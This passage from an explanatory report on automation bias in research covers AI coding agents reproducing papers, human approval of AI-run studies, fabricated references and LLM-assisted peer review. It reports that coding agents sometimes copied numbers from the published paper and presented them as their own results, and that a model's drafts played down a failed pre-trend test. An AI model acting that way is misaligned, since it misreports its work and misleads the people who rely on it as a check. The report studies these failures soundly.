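- **Unequal effort.** Participants received no performance pay and became co-authors of the study however well they did. As Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, skilled coders may have tried harder in human-only teams, while others may have left some of the responsibility to the AI. Only the second of these resembles over-reliance.

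In spring 2025, the researchers also held focus groups with 25 participants. Those from AI-assisted teams recalled using ChatGPT for small tasks, such as writing routine code and locating files, while keeping control of the conceptual work. Their accounts would count against over-reliance, but all the participants already knew the main results. People can also misjudge their own habits, as the pilots who trusted the false fire alert did.

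The public chat transcripts could help explain why AI-assisted teams missed major errors. For each missed error, a researcher could check whether the team had asked ChatGPT about that part of the code and how it had responded. If ChatGPT had approved the faulty lines and the team had moved on, over-reliance would be the likely cause. If the team had never discussed those lines with ChatGPT, distraction or lack of effort would be at least as plausible.

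The experiment meets the second test for automation bias, since human-only teams found errors in the same files within the same seven hours. It comes closer than most cases to meeting the third, because random assignment allows a comparison with teams that didn't have the tool, although working without ChatGPT is not quite the same as using it and trusting it less. Determining whether it meets the first test, that the machine's output was wrong or incomplete, would require an analysis of ChatGPT's responses to the teams. Access to ChatGPT probably reduced the number of major errors that teams found, but automation bias is only one possible reason.

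### What coding agents achieve in 2026

The teams mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a chat window. ChatGPT could run Python, but not the R or Stata code that came with the papers. A coding agent works directly with the files on a computer, where it can install software, run scripts, read the error messages and try again.

CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. In 2024, the best system, which used GPT-4o, solved 19% of the hardest tasks. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected faults in the benchmark and tested newer agents on 39 tasks. One based on Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, and several others solved 97%. Results also depended heavily on the software that connects a model to the computer. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks with one such program and 51% with another.

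Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built a larger test of 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. They removed names and titles from the files so that agents could not easily recognise the papers. Ten tasks lacked the data or code needed for the result, so the right answer was to report that it could not be reproduced.

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
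|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93% | 62% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78% | 36% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given code and data only | 100% | 100% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper as well | 63% | 90% |
| Impossible tasks recognised, given the paper and a prompt to match it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents could read the published paper, they sometimes copied a number from it and presented it as their own result. The prompt in the last row told them to explore defensible alternative analyses and choose the results closest to those in the paper. Having the paper was enough to cause the problem in Claude Code, and the prompt did not make it worse. Codex did much worse with the prompt. The percentages come from only ten tasks, each run three times, but the error is serious for anyone who relies on an agent as a check, because a copied number looks like a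 perfect reproduction.

A similar risk arises when a system keeps revising its work until it matches the paper. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that writes new analysis code from an article's text and compares the output with the published tables. It tries again until a language model scores the match at 95 out of 100 or higher. The mismatches it reports can reveal steps missing from the article. But if a published number is wrong, the system may repeat the mistake to get a match.

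An agent's stated confidence is little help in deciding which results to check. In Nadgir and colleagues' tests of five agents, 93% of runs succeeded, but the agents reported an average confidence of 32%. None of the agents appeared to do better than random guessing at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Reproduction outside the benchmarks

The agents' scores come from selected papers. Apart from the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that had come out the same when people ran the code three times. Ordinary papers are harder to reproduce. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on 64 recent articles that teams of researchers tried to reproduce. The teams fully reproduced 58% when they started from the authors' final dataset but only 28% when they started from the raw data,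 because they then also had to reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and built their variables.

AI can now attempt to check published code on a scale that people could not. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on the data and code for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies with the published findings in 3,460 of the articles (78%), counting their appendices. A discrepancy is not necessarily an important error, so someone still has to decide which ones matter. With so many articles flagged, a flag alone gives an editor little idea of where to look.

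Developers are also training models specifically to replicate research. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that directs coding agents. Faraday outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training.

### People working with an agent

Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether agents help people. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social science papers. Two or three people attempted each paper, in 50 sessions total. In half of the sessions, chosen at random, the person used a coding agent running GPT-5.4. In the other half, they worked without generative AI. Each session lasted up to three hours.

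Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The true difference is probably larger, because five sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none with it did. In 2024, by contrast, AI-assisted teams saved no time. The agent was especially useful for setting up software and running code, and in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions it did everything after the initial setup by itself.

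The study did not assess whether the final answers were correct, so it cannot show whether the participants trusted the agent too much. The sample was also very small, with only five participants, who were co-authors and knew which condition they were in. Nadgir and colleagues point out that their measures miss the understanding of the code and data that people gain by doing the work by hand. Someone might need that understanding to notice a badly built variable. In the 19 sessions where the agent did all the work, the person may have had little reason to open the scripts.

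### Human approval in an AI research workflow

A procedure can also require a person's approval before work continues. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested this with a system that carries out entire social science studies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed a research question for a given dataset, planned the analysis and drafted a paper. In the unconstrained version, the model also wrote the code for the statistics, and nobody intervened. In the constrained version, fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a person had to approve the question, the strategy for showing cause and effect, and the finished paper.

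Three experts assessed 100 runs of each version without knowing which version had produced the work. They found critical failures in 72% of the unconstrained runs and 16% of the constrained ones. The researchers also did an ablation study, removing safeguards to see what each of the two contributed, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Runs with a critical failure | Human approval | No human approval |
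|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

Human approval reduced the failure rate from 52.5% to 32.5%, averaged over the two types of code. Fixed code reduced it from 57.5% to 27.5%, averaged over the two types of oversight. With 40 runs on each side, chance is unlikely to explain the benefit of fixed code (*p* ≈ 0.01) but could explain the benefit of human approval (*p* ≈ 0.1).

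The counting method also favours human approval. If a person withheld a paper because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues recorded a success, because the system had stopped an unreliable claim. By that rule, someone who rejected every paper as flawed would have a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35% of constrained runs lacked a credible strategy for showing cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures. At least 19 of the 100 runs were therefore flawed without counting as failures, presumably because a person had stopped them. Including them would raise the failure rate to at least 35%, which is still only about half the rate without safeguards.

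The researchers did not measure how long the approvers spent on each decision or how often they disagreed with the model, so the study does not show how prone they were to automation bias. In one case, the system compared rural and urban people to try to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. A standard test in the fixed code showed that the two groups had already been following different trends before the scheme began. The model's early drafts played this down, but the person at the final stage refused to approve the paper. The case suggests that it helped approvers to have evidence that did not depend on the model's judgement, much as the students in the 1999 flight experiment had gauges that did not depend on the aid.

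### Which conclusions from 2024 still hold

The 37% reproduction rate for AI-led teams is out of date. Brodeur and colleagues called it a lower bound on what AI could do, and current agents reproduce most results when the code and data are complete. Brodeur and colleagues also found that AI assistance gave no measurable advantage, which is probably no longer true, at least for speed.

The gap in major errors remains a valid finding about the tools of 2024, but none of the 2026 studies above repeats the comparison with current agents. Benchmarks such as CORE-Bench reward an agent for obtaining the published number, even if the code that produces it is faulty. Studies of AI tools that audit papers for planted errors are more relevant, but they do not show how a team of people would behave with such a tool.

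Brodeur and colleagues also concluded that reliable checking still requires expert human judgement. Agents can now get most well-documented code running without human help, but people are still needed to judge whether the code does what the authors describe and whether the design supports the claim. This is because agents sometimes copy numbers they could not have computed, and many AI-run studies had no credible strategy for showing cause and effect. But human checking is a weak safeguard if it is like that of the human-only teams, which missed most of the known errors.

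A journal with a limited budget would probably do best to have an agent run the code and pay an expert to read the parts that build the main variables before seeing the agent's report. This would keep the report from anchoring the expert's judgment and focus human effort on errors that running the code cannot reveal. However, experts who no longer run code may gradually become worse at reading it.

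## References that do not exist

Anyone can detect a reference to a non-existent paper in about a minute by searching for its title, whereas an error in published code can survive for years because finding it takes hours of expert reading. Whether a paper exists is also rarely open to dispute, so reference lists are one of the clearest places to look for automation bias. Two large audits from May 2026 found that non-existent references became much more common after researchers started using LLMs, but the audits' estimates differ by a factor of about twenty.

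### How a model invents a reference

An LLM writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, and without a search tool it does not look references up. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *GhostCite* that the model combines real authors' names, plausible titles and prestigious venues that often occur together in a field. Training on human feedback can make the problem worse because, according to *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), it tends to penalise "I don't know" and reward confident answers.

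Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one example in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a feature in *Nature*. An AI cited a 2022 article on single-session mental health treatment that does not exist. It attributed the article to three psychologists who have published together, one of whom works on that subject. The journal is real, the volume and page numbers are plausible, and the DOI, the unique identifier that publishers assign to an article, begins like others from that journal.

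In an experiment described in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health. It made up 35 of the 176 references (20%). The rate was 6% for major depression and 28% for binge eating disorder. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fake references, and 21 of these led to real but unrelated articles, so the reader has to check that the title of the linked article matches the one cited.

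Other tests give very different rates. Xu and colleagues found that 13 models made up between 14% and 95% of their references on computer science topics. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) tested newer systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1. They found more invalid or inconsistent references when the prompt set stricter citation requirements.

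At GPT-4o's 20% rate of fake references, a one-minute check that nearly always catches them is worthwhile if an uncaught fake would waste more than five minutes.

### An audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most were preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The team looked for references whose titles matched no known work:

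1. They searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model to remove items that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest on Google Scholar, and accepted a title if they found a matching record or consistent citations to it in several papers.

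Some references to real works still failed to match because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess as non-existent references. For example, if 1% of references had failed to match before LLMs and 1.3% did afterwards, they would estimate that 0.3% did not exist. The method estimates the rate of fake references but does not identify which ones are fake.

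| Source | Main fields | Estimated non-existent share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimated 146,932 non-existent references for 2025, assuming that the trends continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample of papers and appear to have scaled up the result.

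Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would also add to the excess, but there is good evidence that LLMs are a major cause. ArXiv subfields with more signs of LLM use in their abstracts had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

Rates of nonexistent references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for single authors and small teams than for large teams. Authors who cited them also tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, they had published 27% fewer. Newcomers know the literature less well, so a false title may look less odd to them, and a small team has fewer people who might notice it.

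Existing checks caught few non-existent references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected contained them at 4.5 times the rate of accepted manuscripts, but an estimated 78.8% of non-existent references still passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically audit reference lists. Zhao and colleagues also took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and compared them with their published versions. They found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained. This comparison covers only papers that some journal published, so it would not show cases where a journal rejected a paper because of its references.

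### The audit in The Lancet

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, led the other audit, a research letter in *The Lancet* covering 2.5 million papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the team's software retrieved the official record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the title cited in the paper. The software then filtered the mismatches and searched for the remaining titles in four databases. The researchers classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained it, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different identifier.

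They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

| Period | Papers with at least one | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers over the whole period, compared with 10.6 for other types. Topaz pointed out in an interview by 林 (2026), *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that reviews have longer reference lists and that researchers often use AI to summarise literature for them. The higher rate therefore does not show that review authors were less careful.

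The software's precision was 91%, so about 9 in 100 references it classed as fabricated were probably real. If these false positives were spread evenly over time, they would make up more than a third of the low 2023 rate, and the true increase would be larger than the reported twelvefold increase. Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not determine what caused the fabrication.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit. Many of the papers were recent, and the publishers may not have known about the problem.

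### Why the counts differ

The totals of 4,046 and 146,932 cover different periods and collections, but the audits' rates for PubMed Central also differ. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate for late 2025 works out at roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August 2025.

Much of the gap probably comes from which references each team checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. An invented paper has no PubMed number of its own, so it could enter the audit only if its reference carried a false one. Most fakes would therefore be among the excluded references.

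The audits also handled uncertain cases differently. The *Lancet* team counted a reference only if it passed a series of filters designed to remove false alarms, so its figure is almost certainly too low. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole rise in unmatched references, which could include real works that databases had failed to index. Their figure could be too high or too low.

*Nature*'s own analysis suggests a rate about seven times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. Working with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, its reporters screened about 4,000 publications from 2025 and manually checked the 100 most suspicious. At least 65, or 1.6% of the full sample, had a reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If that rate held for the whole literature, more than 110,000 publications would have such a reference. Some of these errors may have nothing to do with AI.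 In computer science, Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025, but also in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024.

Faulty checking can greatly overstate how many references are fake. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17% of references in survey papers about AI did not exist. When the reference lists came from the papers' source files, the rate fell to about 0.14%. Most of the supposed fakes had resulted from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references.

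### An expert who had checked

Topaz began his audit after nearly publishing a fabricated reference himself. He had used an AI chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal, and it had inserted the reference without his noticing. "I'm an AI researcher. I know about hallucinations," he told Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He told 林 that he had deliberately checked all of his references because he knew that such tools invent them. After several rounds of revision, the journal's editor queried one, which turned out not to exist. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that it had already passed several layers of peer review.

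Topaz may have overlooked the fake reference during his checks, or the tool may have added it afterwards; his accounts don't make clear which. He had asked for help with the wording and had no particular reason to think the references would change. If the tool added the fake later, his mistake resembles that of the geneticists whose spreadsheets changed gene names, and only checking the final version would have protected him.

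An author named Atallah told Retraction Watch that AI tools added false references each time she refined a draft. She said she deleted some, kept others to verify later in case they were real but hard to find, and then submitted the wrong version. A paper in a dental journal cited a garbled version of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who detects fabricated papers. One of its authors told *Nature* that the team had independently verified ChatGPT's suggestions and had added the garbled reference by accident.

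Cabanac's preprint was real, but the reference to it was wrong. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told Fortune (2026) that some fake references in the conference's papers may have arisen similarly, when authors gave an LLM a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. In such cases the evidence for a claim may exist even if the reader can't find it.

### Carelessness and fraud

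Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent or low-quality papers, also produce fake references. These cases are fraud rather than automation bias, because a mill does not care whether the titles are real and so is not trusting a machine too much.

The distribution of fakes suggests that paper mills don't explain all of them. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of affected papers had only one or two fake references. Topaz told ThePrint (*1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation*, 2026) that many were probably honest mistakes by authors who had not verified AI output. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on arXiv, where the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1.

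Other cases look much more like fraud. The *Lancet* team found that two researchers were core co-authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in a single year. The papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as unrelated as gene editing and gut bacteria. In another paper, on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

We can't infer an author's state of mind from the number of fake references in a paper. A paper mill could invent one reference per paper, while a hurried but honest author could paste in ten fake ones. Some authors may suspect that a reference is false and submit it anyway. Many also neglected to check references for reasons unrelated to AI. In Xu and colleagues' survey, which had 94 valid responses, 41.5% admitted to copying formatted references without checking them, and such references can come from any website. Drafts and chat records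 could show whether an author asked for a reference, saw a warning or tried to find the paper, but neither audit had them.

Carelessly accepting a fake reference meets the three tests for automation bias better than most cases so far. The reference was wrong, a search would have shown this, and the author would have done better to check it or leave it out. It is uncertain how many of the fakes arose this way.

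### How many users are affected

Only a small minority of papers that use LLMs seem to contain fabricated references. Bove reports that an American medical journal found AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, although only 9% of researchers disclosed using AI. If 36% of all biomedical papers in 2025 contained such text, and every fabricated reference came from one of them, the *Lancet* rate implies that about 1 in 165 of these papers had a fabricated reference. *Nature*'s higher rate implies about 1 in 22.

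These figures are rough, because one journal may not be typical and AI-text detectors make mistakes. Many authors also use LLMs only to improve their English, so the rate among those who ask a model for references must be higher, but no one has measured it.

The audits also don't give an over-reliance rate, because nobody knows how many fake references the models offered. Suppose they offered 5,000 for every 10,000 biomedical papers. In late 2025, the *Lancet* audit found about 51 fake references per 10,000 papers, so about 1% would have survived checks by authors, reviewers and editors. Zhao and colleagues' estimate works out at nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or about 28%. Whether researchers seem very careful therefore depends on which estimate is used.

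### Real papers that do not support the claim

A reference can also point to a real paper that does not support the claim it is cited for. Zhao and colleagues consider this problem more common and harder to detect than invented titles. Searching for a title takes a minute, but checking whether a paper supports a claim means reading at least part of it. At 15 minutes each, checking 40 references would take ten hours.

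People often made this mistake before LLMs. *Bibliometric Analysis and a Call for Increased Rigor in Citing Scientific Literature* cites an estimate that 25% of citations in medical journals are inaccurate, about half of them seriously. For one paper on folic acid, the researchers judged 70% of later citations inaccurate. Because the mistake was already so common, an increase due to AI would be harder to detect than the rise in invented titles, and neither audit tried to measure one.

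The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* describes CiteVQA, a test in which models answer questions about a document and identify the passage that supports each answer. The models often answered correctly but identified the wrong passage. A researcher who knows the answer is right may feel little need to open the source.

### New rules in 2026

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked an LLM's output. He argued that readers can't trust anything in a paper with such evidence (FlowingData, 2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), the evidence can include hallucinated references and leftover comments from the model. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026)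 reports that experts on research integrity welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

Conferences have turned to automated screening because most reviewers do not check references thoroughly. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated references that GPTZero, an AI detection company, found in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. ICLR, another large AI conference, worked with GPTZero to screen its 2026 submissions. Of more than 700,000 references, the software flagged 9,000 in around 1,000 manuscripts for manual checking. The conference rejected every paper in which it confirmed a hallucinated reference, but did not disclose how many papers it rejected for this reason.

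Journals differ in how severely they respond to fake references. Alison Johnston, an editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and that she does not let the authors resubmit. Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Screening before publication seems to help, since Grounded AI's software flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in published work. Taylor & Francis is also investigating an editorial with several fake references by two editors of one of its journals, according to Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026).

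Some of the strictest rules come from Chinese journals. *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* (岳, 2026) reports that in October the history journal *Shilin* (《史林》) banned the direct use of AI-generated references that the author has not verified. It also reports that an engineering journal, 《科学技术与工程》, said it would reject or retract papers with fabricated references and refuse all their authors' submissions for three to five years, or permanently in serious cases. The engineering journal's definition of fabrication includes citing a real paper for something it does not say and padding a list with papers the authors have not read, both of which are much harder to check than whether a paper exists.

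## Peer reviewers who use language models

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers to catch mistakes that authors missed, but many reviewers now use LLMs too. If they give too much weight to a model's opinion of a paper, the model's errors could influence which research gets published.

Nearly all the evidence comes from three machine-learning conferences, ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, which publish full papers and rival journals in prestige. Three or four reviewers usually comment on each paper and score it. After the authors reply, a senior researcher called an area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR publishes its reviews, even for rejected papers, so outsiders can study them.

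### Higher scores in AI-assisted reviews

Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The AI Review Lottery* that at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024 were written with help from an LLM. They ran all 28,028 reviews through GPTZero's detector, which flagged about 17.4%. The detector also flagged about 1.7% of reviews from before ChatGPT, so they subtracted that rate as false alarms. They did not correct for AI-assisted reviews that the detector missed, so the figure is a lower bound.

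Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted reviews with human reviews of the same papers, because AI-assisted reviewers might happen to get better papers, which would skew a simple comparison of scores. Scores in the AI-assisted reviews were an average of 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.19). When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

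The researchers also compared acceptance rates by pairing each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had none, requiring the other reviewers' scores to be identical. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Suppose half of all reviewers are hurried and give scores 0.45 points higher than careful reviewers, with or without an LLM. If 30% of the hurried reviewers and 10% of the careful ones use an LLM, hurried reviewers will write 75% of the AI-assisted reviews but only 44% of the others. Scores in AI-assisted reviews will then average 0.14 points higher, even though the LLM has not changed anyone's score. The acceptance result has the same weakness,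 since a lenient reviewer improves a paper's chances whether or not they use an LLM.

There is some evidence that reviewers who use LLMs differ from those who don't. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR and NeurIPS reviews became longer, more fluent and more uniform in language after LLMs appeared, particularly when reviewers had little confidence in their assessments. In AI-assisted reviews, a larger share of the text also summarised the paper and a smaller share discussed its originality.

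An AI-text detector cannot show what a reviewer used the LLM for. One reviewer may have written the critique themselves and asked ChatGPT to correct the English, while another let the model judge the paper by pasting it in and submitting whatever came back.

### Leniency towards weak papers

The gap persisted the following year. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used a different detection method, based on how often a text uses words typical of LLMs, and found substantial AI modification in 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews. In the combined 2024 and 2025 data, AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews of the same paper, by 0.24 points for papers written without detectable AI help and 0.34 points for papers written with it. The difference between these two effects was not quite significant (*p* = 0.058), and it disappeared when they compared papers of similar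 quality.

AI-assisted reviews were more generous mainly to weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper as an indicator of quality and compared the rest. When the set-aside review gave a paper 3 or less, the AI-assisted reviews scored it 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. For better papers, there was almost no difference.

When GPT-4o reviewed a sample of ICLR 2025 papers on its own, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. For papers written without AI help, its scores averaged 1.62 points higher than those of human reviewers.

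The two gaps give a rough idea of how much reviewers deferred to the LLM. If AI-assisted reviewers had adopted GPT-4o's scores, their ratings would have been about 1.6 points higher than other reviewers'. The actual difference was 0.24 points. Even if LLM use caused all of it, that would amount to about one in seven AI-assisted reviewers copying the score, or all of them moving a seventh of the way towards it. The reviewers used various models and prompts, so the true share could be quite different, but wholesale copying would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

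Area chairs don't seem to have copied the model's verdicts either. About 49% of the area chairs' written recommendations at ICLR 2025 showed signs of substantial LLM use. Papers with an AI-assisted recommendation had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than similarly scored papers without one. But when Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked it to decide, it accepted only 44, while the area chairs had accepted 107, so area chairs who followed GPT-4o would have accepted fewer papers.

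### Newer models as reviewers

Some newer models still rate papers too generously. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) collected 50 ICLR 2026 submissions in the versions the reviewers had seen. Human reviewers gave them an average score of 4.3, compared with 6.8 from GPT-5 and 7.9 from two open models, Llama 4 and Qwen3. GPT-5 could partly distinguish good papers from bad ones, since its scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score. The two open models' scores were almost unrelated to the human ones.

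Other models come closer to human scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compares models with human reviewers on 504 ICLR 2026 papers. It measures agreement as 1 minus the distance between two scores, where the distance is a fraction of the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreement with the average of a paper's other reviewers was 0.882, compared with 0.835 for a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.811 and 0.791.

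That does not make Claude a better judge than the people, because human scores vary a lot and a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score could also come close to the average. A more demanding test is whether the scores predict decisions. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, Claude would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The results show that the harm from automation bias depends on the model. A reviewer who adopted GPT-4o's score would usually have rated a weak paper too highly. One who adopted Claude Sonnet 4.6's score might introduce no obvious error, in which case comparing average scores would not reveal the deference.

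### Automated feedback at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a much more limited use of AI, run by the ICLR 2025 organisers. Their system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commented on reviews after reviewers had submitted them. It prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms more specific, pointed out passages in the paper that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewers' scores and did not suggest new criticisms.

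Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would get feedback. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review assigned to get feedback, the system sent suggestions that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs could see. The reviewer was free to ignore them.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
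| Reviews assigned | 22,364 | 22,467 |
| Reviews that got suggestions | None | 18,946 |
| Revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% of those that got suggestions |
| Average increase in length | 7 words | 21 words |
| Changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The acceptance figures compare papers that had no reviews in the feedback group with papers that had at least one.

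The 17-percentage-point gap in revision rates slightly overstates the effect, because the system sent nothing to reviewers whose reviews it classed as good enough. Even if none of those reviewers revised, the revision rate across the whole feedback group was 22.4%, 13 points higher than in the control group. Reviewers who revised after getting suggestions added an average of 80 words.

Average scores changed by about the same amount in both groups. The difference in acceptance rates was not significant, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of about three percentage points.

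Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the average revision. Length may also have swayed the judges. In an earlier NeurIPS experiment, people gave higher ratings to reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

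Thakkar and colleagues estimate that reviewers adopted 17.7% of all the system's suggestions, although those who revised their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama. After feedback that the paper already had results for Llama 2, the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3. Another had complained that a paper covered only one type of visual task. The system generated two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word.

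Copying a sensible question does little harm, and the reviewer had already decided what was wrong with the paper. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI feedback can make reviews more specific without much effect on scores. Because the system never judged the papers itself, the trial is weak evidence about whether reviewers defer to a model's judgement. ICLR's *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality* describes the system's goal as improving the discussion between authors and reviewers, not arguing for or against the paper.

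In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received such feedback. The reviewers considered it relevant but doubted its substance. They welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their authority to evaluate the paper.

### Two policies at ICML 2026

Conferences and journals disagree about what reviewers may do with an LLM. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues found that 21% of 63 AI conferences and 58% of 48 medical journals prohibited reviewers from using AI. Many others allowed it for some purposes, such as improving the wording.

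ICML 2026 had two policies at once. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report a randomised experiment that compared them:

- **Conservative policy.** Reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, apart from inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers.
- **Permissive policy.** Reviewers could use an LLM to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They could not ask it to assess the paper, find strengths and weaknesses, suggest points or questions, or write the review.

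Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and reviewers stated which policy they preferred. The organisers randomised in two ways, and only where nobody objected.

The first randomised papers. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random 10% to the conservative one.

| | Conservative (1,686 papers) | Permissive (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
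| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of the reviews (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

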